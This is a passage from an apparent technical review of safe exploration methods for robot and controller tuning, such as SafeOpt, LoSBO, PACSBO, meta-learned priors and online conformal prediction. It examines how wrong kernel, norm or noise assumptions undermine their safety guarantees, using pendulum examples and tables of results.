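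The number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows with the sixth power of the episode's length. With 1,000 steps and a permitted error of 25, this factor alone comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ episodes, while the largest experiments used about 5,000. The theorem also holds only if the information gain grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of episodes. A Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 meets this condition only with one or two inputs.

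With GPs, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum with a speed limit and a cart with a position limit for ten episodes each and never broke the limits. A version that relied on the GP's mean prediction did break them. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used neural networks, a policy with 750,000 parameters and a λ chosen by hand. There was no safe policy to start from, so the robot first collected 200,000 steps of data during which violations did not count. After that, it broke the constraints much less than other methods. SOOPER doesn't need this period because its backup comes from a simulator or existing data.

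ActSafe's proof uses the worst plausible model, but its implementation only approximates that model. Vignola and colleagues write that such methods replace the worst case with heuristics, "sacrificing the original theoretical guarantees". Their own method draws M random models from the GP prior, clips them to the confidence band as data arrive, and requires the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget on all of them. If M is large enough, at least one is probably close to the real system.

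The required M rises exponentially with B² and with the number of state variables. For two state variables and δ = 0.01, M must be at least 250 if B = 2 and more than 300 billion if B = 5, before allowing for how close the match must be. In theory, a more accurate simulator therefore greatly reduces the computation needed.

Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice. On the pendulum and cart, their method stayed safe in all five runs, while a version that used only the mean prediction did not. For a real race car, they too switched to neural networks, and they started from recorded drives. The car stayed within the budget in three runs, but the proof does not cover that version.

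### When the backup policy is poor

A backup can be poor because it earns little reward or is unsafe. SOOPER handles low reward well. Wendl and colleagues trained three backups for a point robot among obstacles, each with a different degree of caution for a different gap between simulator and reality. The learner reached near-optimal reward from all three without exceeding the budget. It also remained safe when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the backups had trained without disturbances.

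A backup that only stops the robot can keep it safe but does little to help it learn. To test this, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the robot's goal, which made the goal harder to find. A learner that started from a policy for the larger goal and braked in an emergency stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Learners that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, whether they used the trained policy or the brakes as a backup.

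If the backup itself exceeds the budget, the switching rule has no safe policy to switch to. Suppose the backup has a cost of 15 per episode and the budget is 10. Once the learner has enough data to estimate this correctly, the test fails at the first step, unless some first action leads to a state where the backup does better. The rule then switches to the backup, even though the backup is predicted to exceed the budget. Training does not help, because the simulated episodes also end at the first step. Wendl and colleagues did not test this case, since all their backups were cautious enough to meet the budget before learning began.

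## When the assumed smoothness is wrong

A user can get the mean or the kernel of a GP prior wrong, but a wrong kernel is more dangerous. Measurements move a wrong mean towards the truth where the learner takes them, and the confidence band stays wide elsewhere. A kernel that is too smooth makes the band too narrow, and the measured values cannot widen it while the hyperparameters stay fixed.

### A lengthscale twice too long

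Suppose a pendulum's safety margin really varies with a lengthscale of 0.5 in the feedback gain, but the engineer assumes 1. The prior mean is zero, the prior standard deviation is 10 degrees, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. Trials at gains of 0 and 1 both return a margin of 7 degrees. For the untested gain of 0.5, the GP then gives:

| Lengthscale | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Band (β = 2) | Stated risk that the gain is unsafe |
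|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 7.4° | 6.0° | −4.5° to 19.4° | 11% |
| 1 (assumed) | 7.6° | 1.9° | 3.8° to 11.5° | 0.003% |

The two predictions are almost the same, but the assumed lengthscale makes the band a third as wide as it should be. The algorithm certifies the gain and calculates a risk of about one in 30,000, but the actual risk is one in nine.

Suppose the engineer tries this gain and the margin is −5 degrees, so the rod falls. This reading is two standard deviations from the prediction under the correct lengthscale and almost six under the assumed one. Yet the band at the next untested gain, 0.25, is now ±1.6 degrees, the same width as if the reading had been the expected 7.6.

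A wrong mean does less harm. Suppose the lengthscale is correct but the prior mean is 10 degrees too high everywhere. After the same two trials, this error shifts the prediction at a gain of 0.5 by only 0.6 degrees, while the band there is still ±12 degrees. At a gain of 3, far from the data, the full error of 10 degrees remains, but this is only half of the band's ±20 degrees. A wrong mean becomes dangerous when the user trusts it enough to reduce the kernel's variance or the norm bound B.

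The theory also shows that an error in the mean is easier to correct than a lengthscale that is too long. If the error in the mean has norm M, it shifts the prediction by at most Mσₙ(x), so raising B by M restores the guarantee. If the assumed lengthscale is twice the true one, there may be no large enough B. For example, when the assumed lengthscale is ℓ = 1, a kernel-shaped bump with a lengthscale of 0.5 has infinite norm under the assumed kernel, because 0.5 is less than ℓ/√2. Assuming too short a lengthscale is much less harmful. A squared exponential lengthscale of half the true value raises the norm by at most a factor of √2 per input, which a larger B can cover, although exploration is then slower.

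### Violation rates with too small a norm bound

To find out how often wrong assumptions cause real violations, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on functions whose norm they knew. They generated 100 functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel. They set each safety threshold a little below the function's average, so that part of the range was unsafe. SafeOpt then ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run and δ = 0.01. It always had the correct kernel and a correct Lipschitz constant, and only the width of the band differed:

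| Setting | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| β = 2, no formula | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |

Final performance is the value of the best setting found, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

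When the norm bound was set to a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function (13.4%) tried an unsafe setting, above the theorem's limit of 1%. The average over all functions was below 1%, but the limit applies to each function separately, and a low average is little reassurance to an engineer whose one machine corresponds to one function.

Fiedler and colleagues also gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a lengthscale four times too long, this time with Matérn kernels. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but only 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the average rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate. Both are about ten times the promised rate. When they instead used a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions and kept the lengthscale correct, performance hardly changed. They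 suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the type of kernel. This fits the results of Tonini and colleagues, who found poor coverage with several types of kernel.

### Fixed values of β

The last row of the table shows the usual practice. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier SafeOpt implementation that computed β from the theorem. Implementers instead chose a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. With β = 2, up to 28.6% of runs on a single function were unsafe.

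In a separate test without SafeOpt, they drew 10,000 random datasets of 100 points for each of 100 functions and checked whether a band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, it didn't for 27% of the datasets. The failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so for most functions the band must have failed either nearly always or nearly never. Repeating an experiment on the same machine would therefore do little to average out the risk.

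A constant β that has worked on many robots may still be useful, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that it solves a different problem. If violations are unacceptable from the first trial, nobody can tune β by watching for violations. They describe the behaviour of such implementations as cautious, which suits a robot that can survive an occasional crash.

The theoretical band has also become less conservative. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a formula that follows from a dissertation by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

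β = B + (σ/√λ) √(ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The determinant depends on the settings actually tried and replaces the information gain γ, which assumes the most informative settings possible. For the three trials in the first pendulum example, this reduces β from 3.42 under the older formula to 2.44. Nearly all of that 2.44 is B, which the formula cannot determine.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

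Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the many ways to express an RKHS norm, looking for one that would turn engineering knowledge into a number. Some expressions use the function's values at finitely many points. These require exact values, which are unavailable for an unknown function, and in numerical use they generally give only lower bounds. Others write the norm as a weighted sum over the kernel's basis functions, or as an integral that penalizes high frequencies. These help interpret a large norm, but an engineer does not know the frequency content of a safety margin before measuring it. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that a numerical bound cannot currently be derived from realistic assumptions, except in trivial cases.

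Engineers often know how far a quantity can range and how steeply it can change, but these limits do not bound the norm, because a margin with a kink can satisfy both.

Most other kernel methods avoid this problem because their algorithms never use the value of the target function's norm, although their theory requires the norm to be finite. SafeOpt needs the value to decide what to try next. Recent work often keeps this requirement. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about measurement noise but still assumes the norm is known. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that the usual bounds depend on a known or estimated norm and a correctly chosen kernel.

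### Why a very large bound is no cure

If an engineer who cannot calculate B chooses a huge value instead, the algorithm may certify only a narrow range of gains, or none at all. In the first pendulum example, after one trial at the factory setting with a margin of 15 degrees, the algorithm certifies gains within 0.44 of that setting if B = 2, within 0.27 if B = 4, and within 0.09 if B = 10. If B = 14, it cannot certify even the gain it has just tried. Repeating that trial would reduce the uncertainty enough for the search to begin, but the search could then move only about 0.1 in either direction.

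Fiedler and colleagues found the same effect. Even with the correct bound, 30.4% of runs never started, and doubling the bound raised that share to 68.3%. An engineer therefore has little room to add a safety factor. An engineer who cannot tell whether the true norm is 2 or 200 also cannot judge whether a bound of 20 is cautious.

### Resting safety on slope and noise

Fiedler and colleagues propose removing the GP from the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), assumes that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance and that no measurement is off by more than E. After a trial at xₜ with result yₜ, it adds every setting x for which

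yₜ − E − L|x − xₜ| ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes one line. The true value at xₜ is at least yₜ − E, and between xₜ and x the function can fall by at most L|x − xₜ|. If both limits are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting, whatever the kernel, the lengthscale or β. The GP only chooses which of the safe settings to try next, so users can tune it freely.

In the pendulum example, the slope limit L is 20 degrees per unit of gain and E is 0.1 degrees. After the first trial, LoSBO certifies gains within 0.745 of the factory setting, compared with 0.44 for the GP band. After all three trials, LoSBO certifies gains from −0.745 to 1.495, compared with −0.50 to 1.25 for the GP band. The norm bound of 2 implies the slope limit, so LoSBO assumes less and still certifies a wider range here.

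LoSBO also did well in the tests by Fiedler and colleagues. It had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. The absence of violations is not independent evidence of safety, because they computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, and the proof rules out violations when L and E are correct. The tests do show how well LoSBO explores. They have no theorem about exploration and suspect that LoSBO could get stuck on some functions, though they never saw this happen.

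An engineer can judge a slope limit more easily than a norm. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the limit, L, from physics or from a detailed simulation, but the simulator may be wrong. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve the problem either, because those trials must already be safe. The 2026 review calls finding such a limit "not trivial", though it also reports that engineers have used the method to tune a car's lateral controller.

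The slope is hardest to limit near the edge of stability. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by *a* at every step. Over 100,000 steps, a disturbance shrinks to almost nothing if *a* = 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if *a* = 1.0001. A limit large enough to cover this change would leave LoSBO hardly able to move anywhere else.

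The noise limit is easier to obtain from a sensor's data sheet, but assuming a limit excludes normally distributed noise, which has no maximum. If E is four standard deviations, a reading will be too high by more than E about once in 30,000 trials. LoSBO also relies on single readings, so repeating a trial does not allow a smaller E. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the largest possible noise in their experiments, though they leave this choice to the user. With a smaller E, a setting just above the threshold could be safe but return a reading below it, and the operator might stop the machine unnecessarily.

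A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid of settings that SafeOpt needs. Its safe set consists of balls around the settings already tried, and an ordinary numerical optimizer can search each ball. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with two, six and ten inputs, but compared it only with random search.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another response keeps the norm but estimates it during the search. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, start from the norm of the GP's mean function, which is computable. This norm approaches the true one from below as measurements fill the range, so using it alone would be too optimistic. They train a small neural network to extrapolate from it, then check the result against random functions that pass through the measured points, up to noise, and have extra kernel-shaped bumps at random places. The estimate must be at least the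 average norm of these functions plus a margin for the finite sample.

In an example with a true norm of 1, the required value was 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. By the theorem, the estimate is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ if the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true norm. An engineer cannot check this condition because it depends on the unknown norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann say that the condition can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the random bumps are too small. They have not proved that the whole search is safe, and leave that to future work. On a real rotary pendulum, PACSBO tuned two controller settings in 15 trials without a failure.

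The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues comes with such a proof. At each step, it draws 1,000 random functions and uses one of their largest norms as B. It skips the very largest so that a few extreme functions do not stop the search. The settings in their experiments allow a 10% chance that the estimate is too small and a 1% chance that the confidence band fails even with a correct norm. The theorem therefore guarantees safety with a probability of only 89%, and that guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

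The new assumption is that the norms of the true function and the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to imposing a prior on the true function. An engineer has only one true function and cannot test which distribution it came from, yet the choice of distribution matters. They combine about 500 bumps with heights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and point out that the norm could be as high as 500. But the squared norm of such a sum averages 500/3, so before there is much data, a typical random function has a norm of about 13. A true function with a norm of 100 would be far outside the typical range of the random functions.

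Their numerical check does not cover that case. They generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and the method underestimated the norms of two of them, well within the permitted 10%. These functions had the same form as the random ones and norms below the typical value, which made the check easier to pass.

Tokmak and colleagues also state that the 10% risk covers all steps together, but the theorem covers only a single step. According to the proof, the algorithm keeps the smallest estimate so far, which is too low if any of the estimates is too low. If two estimates are each too low in 10% of cases, the smaller can be too low in up to 20%, and the theorem does not limit how far this risk rises over 30 steps.

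Tokmak and colleagues trained policies for six simulated robots and vehicles, changed the simulations, and then tuned one to eight correction terms. Their method improved the reward in all six without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often violated it with a small norm bound, and with a large one it was mostly overcautious or stopped early. All 30 trials on the rotary pendulum were safe. The method makes progress partly by estimating separate norms for small regions around the trials. A function is often smoothest where the system works well, so a local norm can be much smaller than the global one.

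*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues this line of work using superconvergence, the unusually fast improvement of kernel interpolation when a function is smoother than membership of the function space requires. In one example, the paper fits a function to 50 data points and checks the error bound from the estimated norm on a fine grid, which is possible only when the true function is known. An engineer who relied on superconvergence would have to know that the safety margin has this extra smoothness.

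### Allowing for unknown lengthscales

The usual way to choose a lengthscale is to pick the value that makes the measurements most probable. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain that this is risky with little data, because short and long lengthscales can then fit the measurements about equally well. The pendulum example at the start of this section is an extreme case. With two equal readings of 7 degrees and a fixed variance, this method gives an infinite lengthscale, because a constant function fits the readings best. The engineer's wrong value of 1 would look cautious by comparison.

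Capone and colleagues keep a range of lengthscales instead of one value. They start with a prior distribution over lengthscales, update it with the data, and find an interval from ℓ₁ to ℓ₂ that contains the true lengthscale with high probability. They then compute the standard deviation with the shortest lengthscale, ℓ₁, and multiply it by √(ℓ₂/ℓ₁) for each input. The lengthscale also affects the prediction, so they widen the band by adding 2‖y‖/σ to β, where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of measurements. For the two readings of 7 degrees with noise of 1 degree, this term alone is about 20.

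This band is too wide to use, and the multiplier grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each lengthscale is uncertain by a factor of two, the multiplier is 1.4 for one input and about 1,450 for 21 inputs. Capone and colleagues therefore dropped both corrections in their experiments and set β to 2, so they tested only the effect of the shorter lengthscale. Their formula takes the square root of β, so the band extends 1.4 standard deviations on each side. A calibrated band of this width would miss about 16% of points.

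| Dataset | Inputs | Training points | Ordinary GP | Average over lengthscales | Shortest plausible lengthscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Wine quality | 11 | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 21 | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 21 | 10,000 | 97% | not run | 1% |

The last three columns give the share of test points outside the band. On the robot arm, the ordinary GP's band missed nearly all the test points, and 12 times as much data made almost no difference. Some misses may come from noise, because the test compares a band for the underlying function with noisy measurements. This could also explain why the bands for house prices became less reliable with more data.

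In a simulated control task with ten training points, Capone and colleagues used the band to decide how strongly a robot arm should correct its errors. The resulting controller reached the required accuracy, while controllers based on the ordinary GP and on the average over lengthscales did not.

Their guarantee assumes, instead of a norm bound, that the true function is a random draw from a GP whose lengthscales come from the chosen prior. An engineer can state a plausible range of lengthscales more easily than a norm, and data from similar machines can support that range, as in SaMBO's hyperparameter search. But the engineer cannot tell from one machine whether its function is a typical draw. The assumption is different from a norm bound rather than weaker, because random draws from a GP are rougher than the functions in its RKHS and usually have an infinite norm.

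### Allowing for functions outside the space

*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) allows the true function to lie outside the assumed space. It requires only that some function in that space, with a norm of at most B, be within ε of the true function everywhere. This assumption suits the pendulum's residual, which has an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel, although smooth functions can approximate it closely.

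The approximation error acts like a small, systematic measurement error at every trial. After t trials, it can shift the prediction by up to ε√(t/λ) standard deviations, so Bogunovic and Krause add this amount to β. The added amount grows with t because systematic errors do not average out. Lew and colleagues found the same growth with √t when the features of a neural network could not represent a system exactly.

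Bogunovic and Krause developed the band to find good settings quickly, and their theorems do not cover safety. Certifying a setting would require subtracting a further ε from the lower edge, because the band contains the approximating function and the true one may lie up to ε below it. In the first pendulum example, an allowance of ε = 1 degree would reduce the range certified by the first trial from 0.44 to 0.31. That reduction is moderate, but the engineer must now know ε as well as B and the kernel. An engineer can calculate how closely a given function space approximates a known formula, such as the difference between a sine and a straight line. When the error is unknown, measurements can refute a value of ε but never confirm it, as with B.

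Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm does not need to know ε, but safe exploration cannot use it as it stands because it may try unsafe settings. It repeatedly tries the most uncertain remaining setting and discards those that appear worse than others, using bands that may be invalid. Bogunovic and Krause prove that a nearly optimal setting survives this process.

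## When past tasks or models do not represent the new system

Data from earlier machines can support an assumed norm or lengthscale only if the new machine resembles them. The new machine may be a rare exception, or it may have changed since the engineer collected the data. The earlier data may also leave out the dangerous cases.

### What twenty earlier tasks can show

Suppose an engineer checks a learned prior on 20 earlier pendulums, and the confidence band contains the true safety margin on every one. If the band fails on a share p of all pendulums, the chance that 20 independent ones all pass is (1 − p)²⁰, which is still 5% when p is 13.9%. So at 95% confidence, 20 successes cannot rule out that the band fails on about one pendulum in seven.

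| Earlier tasks, all passed | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

More measurements on each pendulum do not improve these figures, because each pendulum counts only once. Rothfuss and colleagues had 20 earlier tasks for their robot and 40 for each family of test functions, so even with no failures, the true failure rates could be as high as 14% and 7%. The robot's tasks were also different movements of one machine, not independent draws from a population of machines.

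Choosing the kernel using the same tasks weakens the evidence further. If an engineer tries 20 kernels on 20 tasks and keeps one that passes them all, a simple correction for the repeated tests raises the 14% to 26%. The calculation also assumes that the new pendulum comes from the same population as the earlier ones, so it does not cover the systematic differences that Rothfuss and colleagues warn about.

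### Coverage for the average task

Yuan and Doan (2024), in *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*, make coverage a condition of training. Their method, Trust-Bayes, fits a prior to many earlier functions but accepts it only if its intervals provably contain the true value often enough, both before and after the new data arrive. With n earlier functions and t test points on each, the proven coverage is

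(1 − 2q) × [observed coverage − (1 + 1/√t) √(ln(2/q)/(2n))],

where the user may choose any q between 0 and 0.5. With 20 functions and 100 test points on each, this is at most about 60%, even if every interval contained the true value. Proving 90% takes about 440 functions.

Yuan and Doan used 2,000 functions in their simulation. Half of these had slow, large oscillations, and the other half had fast ones that were at least ten times smaller. They fitted a GP with a constant mean and a squared exponential kernel, which suited neither kind well. The table shows how often intervals with a nominal level of 90% contained the true value on 10,000 new functions:

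| Training | Before any data | After 20 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (most probable prior) | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| Trust-Bayes | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The standard intervals mainly missed the half of the functions with large oscillations. If all the misses were in that half, coverage there was only 26% before any data were observed. Good coverage on the other half would not protect an engineer whose machine belonged to the half with large oscillations.

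Trust-Bayes corrected this by widening the intervals, but it still guarantees coverage only on average. A 90% guarantee allows one function in ten to lie outside its intervals everywhere. The average is also taken over randomly drawn inputs, whereas a safe learner tends to choose inputs near the edge of the certified set, where errors in the intervals matter most.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, aim to keep the agent safe on each individual new task. They train on many simulated tasks and learn a near-optimal policy for each distinct kind, plus one cautious policy that is safe on all of them. On the new task, they start with the cautious policy and gradually mix in better ones. The method requires that the new task come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and that some policy satisfy the constraint by some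 margin on every possible task.

For a risk parameter δ, the algorithm starts from ln²(δ)/δ² training tasks, which is 530 for δ = 0.1 and about 212,000 for δ = 0.01. Collecting that many tasks is feasible in a simulator but not with real machines. In a simulated grid world, the method stayed safe and learned faster than the methods it was compared with, but the test tasks came from the distribution that the theory assumes.

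The safety constraint also concerns an expected value. A mixed policy picks one of its component policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. Suppose the constraint value must be at least zero, and the cautious policy scores 0.1 while a faster one scores −0.4. A mixture that uses the faster policy in one episode out of five scores exactly zero and counts as safe, although the faster policy alone would violate the constraint.

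### Records that contain no failures

Data from earlier safe exploration lack examples of constraint violations, where information would be most useful. Rothfuss and colleagues deliberately used SafeOpt data without any violations because a company with a history of safe tuning would have the same kind of records.

Records that leave out unsafe results can make a setting look safer than it is. Suppose the safety margin at a high gain is normally distributed across all pendulums, with a mean of 5 degrees and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The gain is then unsafe on 31% of pendulums. If the records include this gain only for pendulums on which it was safe, the recorded margins have a mean of 10.1 degrees and a standard deviation of 7.0 degrees. A normal prior fitted to them gives a risk of 7%, less than a quarter of the true risk.

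A calibration test on held-out data cannot reveal this error, because the held-out data have the same gap. F-PACOH's random inputs probably do little to correct it, because they mainly restore uncertainty at gains that no earlier pendulum tried, and this gain has plenty of data. The same gap can also make the lengthscale wrong. If the margin changes slowly in the safe region and falls steeply beyond it, a lengthscale fitted to the safe data will be too long at the edge.

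*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives an example of how much information failures add. The task is to infer which cells of a grid are unsafe from safe paths across it. After four demonstrations, 256 unsafe sets were still possible, the same number that eight undecided cells would allow. Adding unsafe paths reduced the number to three.

The method infers those unsafe paths without anyone having to drive them. It assumes that each demonstrator took the optimal safe path, so any better path must break the constraint. SafeOpt's records do not support this inference, because SafeOpt may have avoided a gain either because it was dangerous or only because the confidence band there was still too wide. An engineer who wants data from beyond the boundary has to get them from a simulator or expendable hardware.

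### New states under the same physics

Exploration itself causes distribution shift, because each step takes the system into states that are rare in the data. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) addresses this for a drone that must learn to land quickly. Near the ground, the air exerts forces on the drone that the nominal model does not describe. Slow landings are safe but reveal little about the forces in a fast one.

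The method trains a neural network to predict the residual force, seeking the prediction that does best in the worst case compatible with the data. How much the prediction relies on the network depends on the ratio of a state's frequency in the data to its frequency on the proposed path. Where this ratio is small, the prediction returns to a base distribution that the user chooses, much as a GP returns to its prior. A base distribution that is too narrow would therefore cause the same overconfidence as a bad GP prior.

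Liu and colleagues prove two limits on the error. In the first, the average squared error on the proposed path is at most W times a quantity computed from the training data, where W is the largest ratio of a state's frequency on the path to its frequency in the data. If 5% of the data come from the upper half of the speed range and half of the proposed landing takes place there, W is about 10. If the data contain no speeds from the upper half of the range, W is infinite and the limit is useless.

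The other limit applies outside the data and says that the error grows by at most (L + L̂)ε at a distance ε from the data, where L and L̂ are the steepest slopes of the true force and the learned one. As in LoSBO, the user has to assume L. The proof also mistakenly replaces the squared error (y − ŷ)² with |y² − ŷ²|. If the true force y is 1 and the prediction ŷ is −1, the squared error is 4, but the replacement is 0.

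Another theorem uses the largest force error to bound how far the drone can stray from its path. The algorithm draws a tube of that width around each candidate path, discards the paths whose tubes leave the safe set, and flies the most aggressive one left. The proven limits are hard to compute, so the algorithm instead uses β times the largest predicted standard deviation on the path, with β = 0.5 for a pendulum and β = 1 for the drone. If the errors are normally distributed, the error at the most uncertain state exceeds this value 62% of the time for the pendulum and 32% for the drone.

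In the simulations, the algorithm started with gentle movements and moved on to more aggressive ones without leaving the safe set. The pendulum had to follow a swinging motion in an unknown wind without exceeding 1.5 radians. The drone had to touch down at less than 1 m/s, and a neural network trained on real flights simulated the ground forces. The drone learned to land faster than it did with GPs, whose kernels Liu and colleagues found hard to tune. Because β was small, these results support the learning method more than the guarantee.

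The theory also assumes that the physics stays the same and only the visited states change. A new payload or a worn motor changes the force at states the drone has already visited, and no ratio of frequencies can account for that. The backup policies of Wendl and colleagues can cover such a change only if it stays within the simulator error the engineer allowed for.

### Adjusting the band after each violation

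Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set the width of a band from observed errors, without assuming a kernel or a norm. An engineer could compute the width in advance from recorded data. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning among other moving agents, points out that this fails if conditions have changed since the recording, for example because traffic is denser. The paper adds a correction for the shift. Online conformal prediction instead keeps adjusting the width on the new system.

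Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, apply this to SafeOpt. The user chooses the number of trials T and the share α of them that may be unsafe. Their algorithm, Safe-BOCP, keeps a counter c, which it updates after each trial:

new c = c + η(e − a),

where e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The step size η determines how strongly the algorithm reacts, and a is set slightly below α:

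a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − c₁)/η)/(T − 1),

where c₁ is the counter's starting value. The counter determines β for the next trial. If c is between 0 and 1, β is the width at which a normal distribution has probability c, so c = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. If c is zero or less, β is zero. If c is 1 or more, β is infinite and the algorithm may use only the initial safe set.

The table shows a made-up run with 50 trials, α = 0.3, η = 2 and a starting value of 0.95, which give a = 0.285:

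| Trial | Counter before the trial | β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.96 | safe |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | safe |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0 | unsafe |
| 4 | 1.24 | infinite | safe (initial set) |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.97 | safe |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | |

After two safe trials, the algorithm already ignores the GP's uncertainty and accepts any setting whose predicted margin is not negative. After the violation in trial 3, it returns to the initial safe set for only one trial.

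The guarantee follows from counting violations, which can happen only while c is below 1. Each violation raises c by η, and each trial lowers it by ηa, so the total number of violations cannot exceed Tα, which is 15 in this example. This bound holds for any constraint function and any kernel, and for the actual task, not just the average one. It requires the initial set to stay safe and the learner to be able to observe every violation.

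But this only limits the violation rate, whereas SafeOpt aims for no violations at all. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every positive α, but it fails if Tα is below 1, because the target then permits no violations and the first exploratory trial can still be unsafe. The method suits a film recommender, where an occasional bad suggestion is acceptable, but not a pendulum that breaks when it falls.

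An engineer could make the rule more cautious without losing the guarantee. The counting argument depends only on the return to the initial set when c reaches 1, so β could stay at 2 or more the rest of the time. The counter would then serve as a backup in case the kernel turns out to be wrong.

### Results with a misspecified kernel

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule with a squared exponential kernel whose lengthscale was three times too long. SafeOpt was given the constraint function's norm under the correct kernel. In noiseless runs of 50 trials, SafeOpt's average violation rate was above 30% for much of the run before falling below that level. Safe-BOCP stayed within its target of α = 0.3 throughout. It reached 97.5% of the best possible value after 20 trials, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% after 25.

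In shorter runs of 20 trials with α = 0.1, SafeOpt had no violations when the kernel and norm bound were both adequate. It reached about 83% of the best value, and Safe-BOCP reached 84.5%, so allowing Safe-BOCP two violations improved the result very little. With the wrong lengthscale, SafeOpt's violation rate exceeded 10%, while Safe-BOCP's stayed below 10% and it reached about 87.5% of the best value.

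Noisy measurements can make an unsafe trial look safe, so Zhang and colleagues count a trial as unsafe whenever its measured margin is below a positive threshold. For 25 trials with normal noise and a 10% risk of missing the target, the threshold is about 2.6 times the noise's standard deviation. In a simulated chemical reactor with two settings, this version met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt met it only when the noise was large, because its formula for β then gives a wider band.

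### Tracking a system that changes

Online conformal prediction can react before an accident when it is applied to the dynamics. The learner compares each predicted state with the observed state and widens the band if the prediction was too far off. A poor prediction in the middle of the safe region does no harm, so the band can adapt without a violation.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses such a band for robots whose hidden properties change. Its filter allows an action only if the predicted safety margin exceeds an allowance proportional to the band's width. The proof assumes the band keeps its stated coverage at each step. According to the paper, a guarantee of zero failures would require complete knowledge of the dynamics, "which is impossible in many settings". *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement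 Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines a similar band with exploration and addresses the shift that data collection causes.

Coverage over a long run is a weaker guarantee than coverage at each step, because the failures can all occur when the system is hardest to control. For example, if a drone carries a heavy load for one minute of every hour and the band fails during that whole minute, the band's coverage is still 98.3%.

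Residual models also have a measurement problem, which *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) addresses. The adjustment needs the true value of the residual, but sensors do not measure it directly. For a pendulum, the learner would have to calculate acceleration from two velocity readings. If each reading has noise of 0.01 rad/s and they are 10 milliseconds apart, the calculated acceleration has noise of 1.4 rad/s², which is larger than many of the errors the learner must detect.

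### Detecting a harmful prior

A learner could also test whether the prior still applies and discard it if not, instead of widening the band. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) train a robot's policy and prove a limit on how badly it performs on average in environments like those it trained on. If it performs significantly worse than that limit in new environments, the robot is probably outside its training distribution. The test limits the rates of false alarms and missed shifts, and ignores changes that do not affect performance.

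Suppose the limit on the robot's failure rate is 10%. Three failures in five trials would have a probability of less than 1%, which is strong evidence of a shift. Farid and colleagues also needed only a handful of trials in their examples. But a safe learner cannot wait for three crashes, so it would have to test an early warning sign, such as a margin below 10 degrees or a measurement outside the band.

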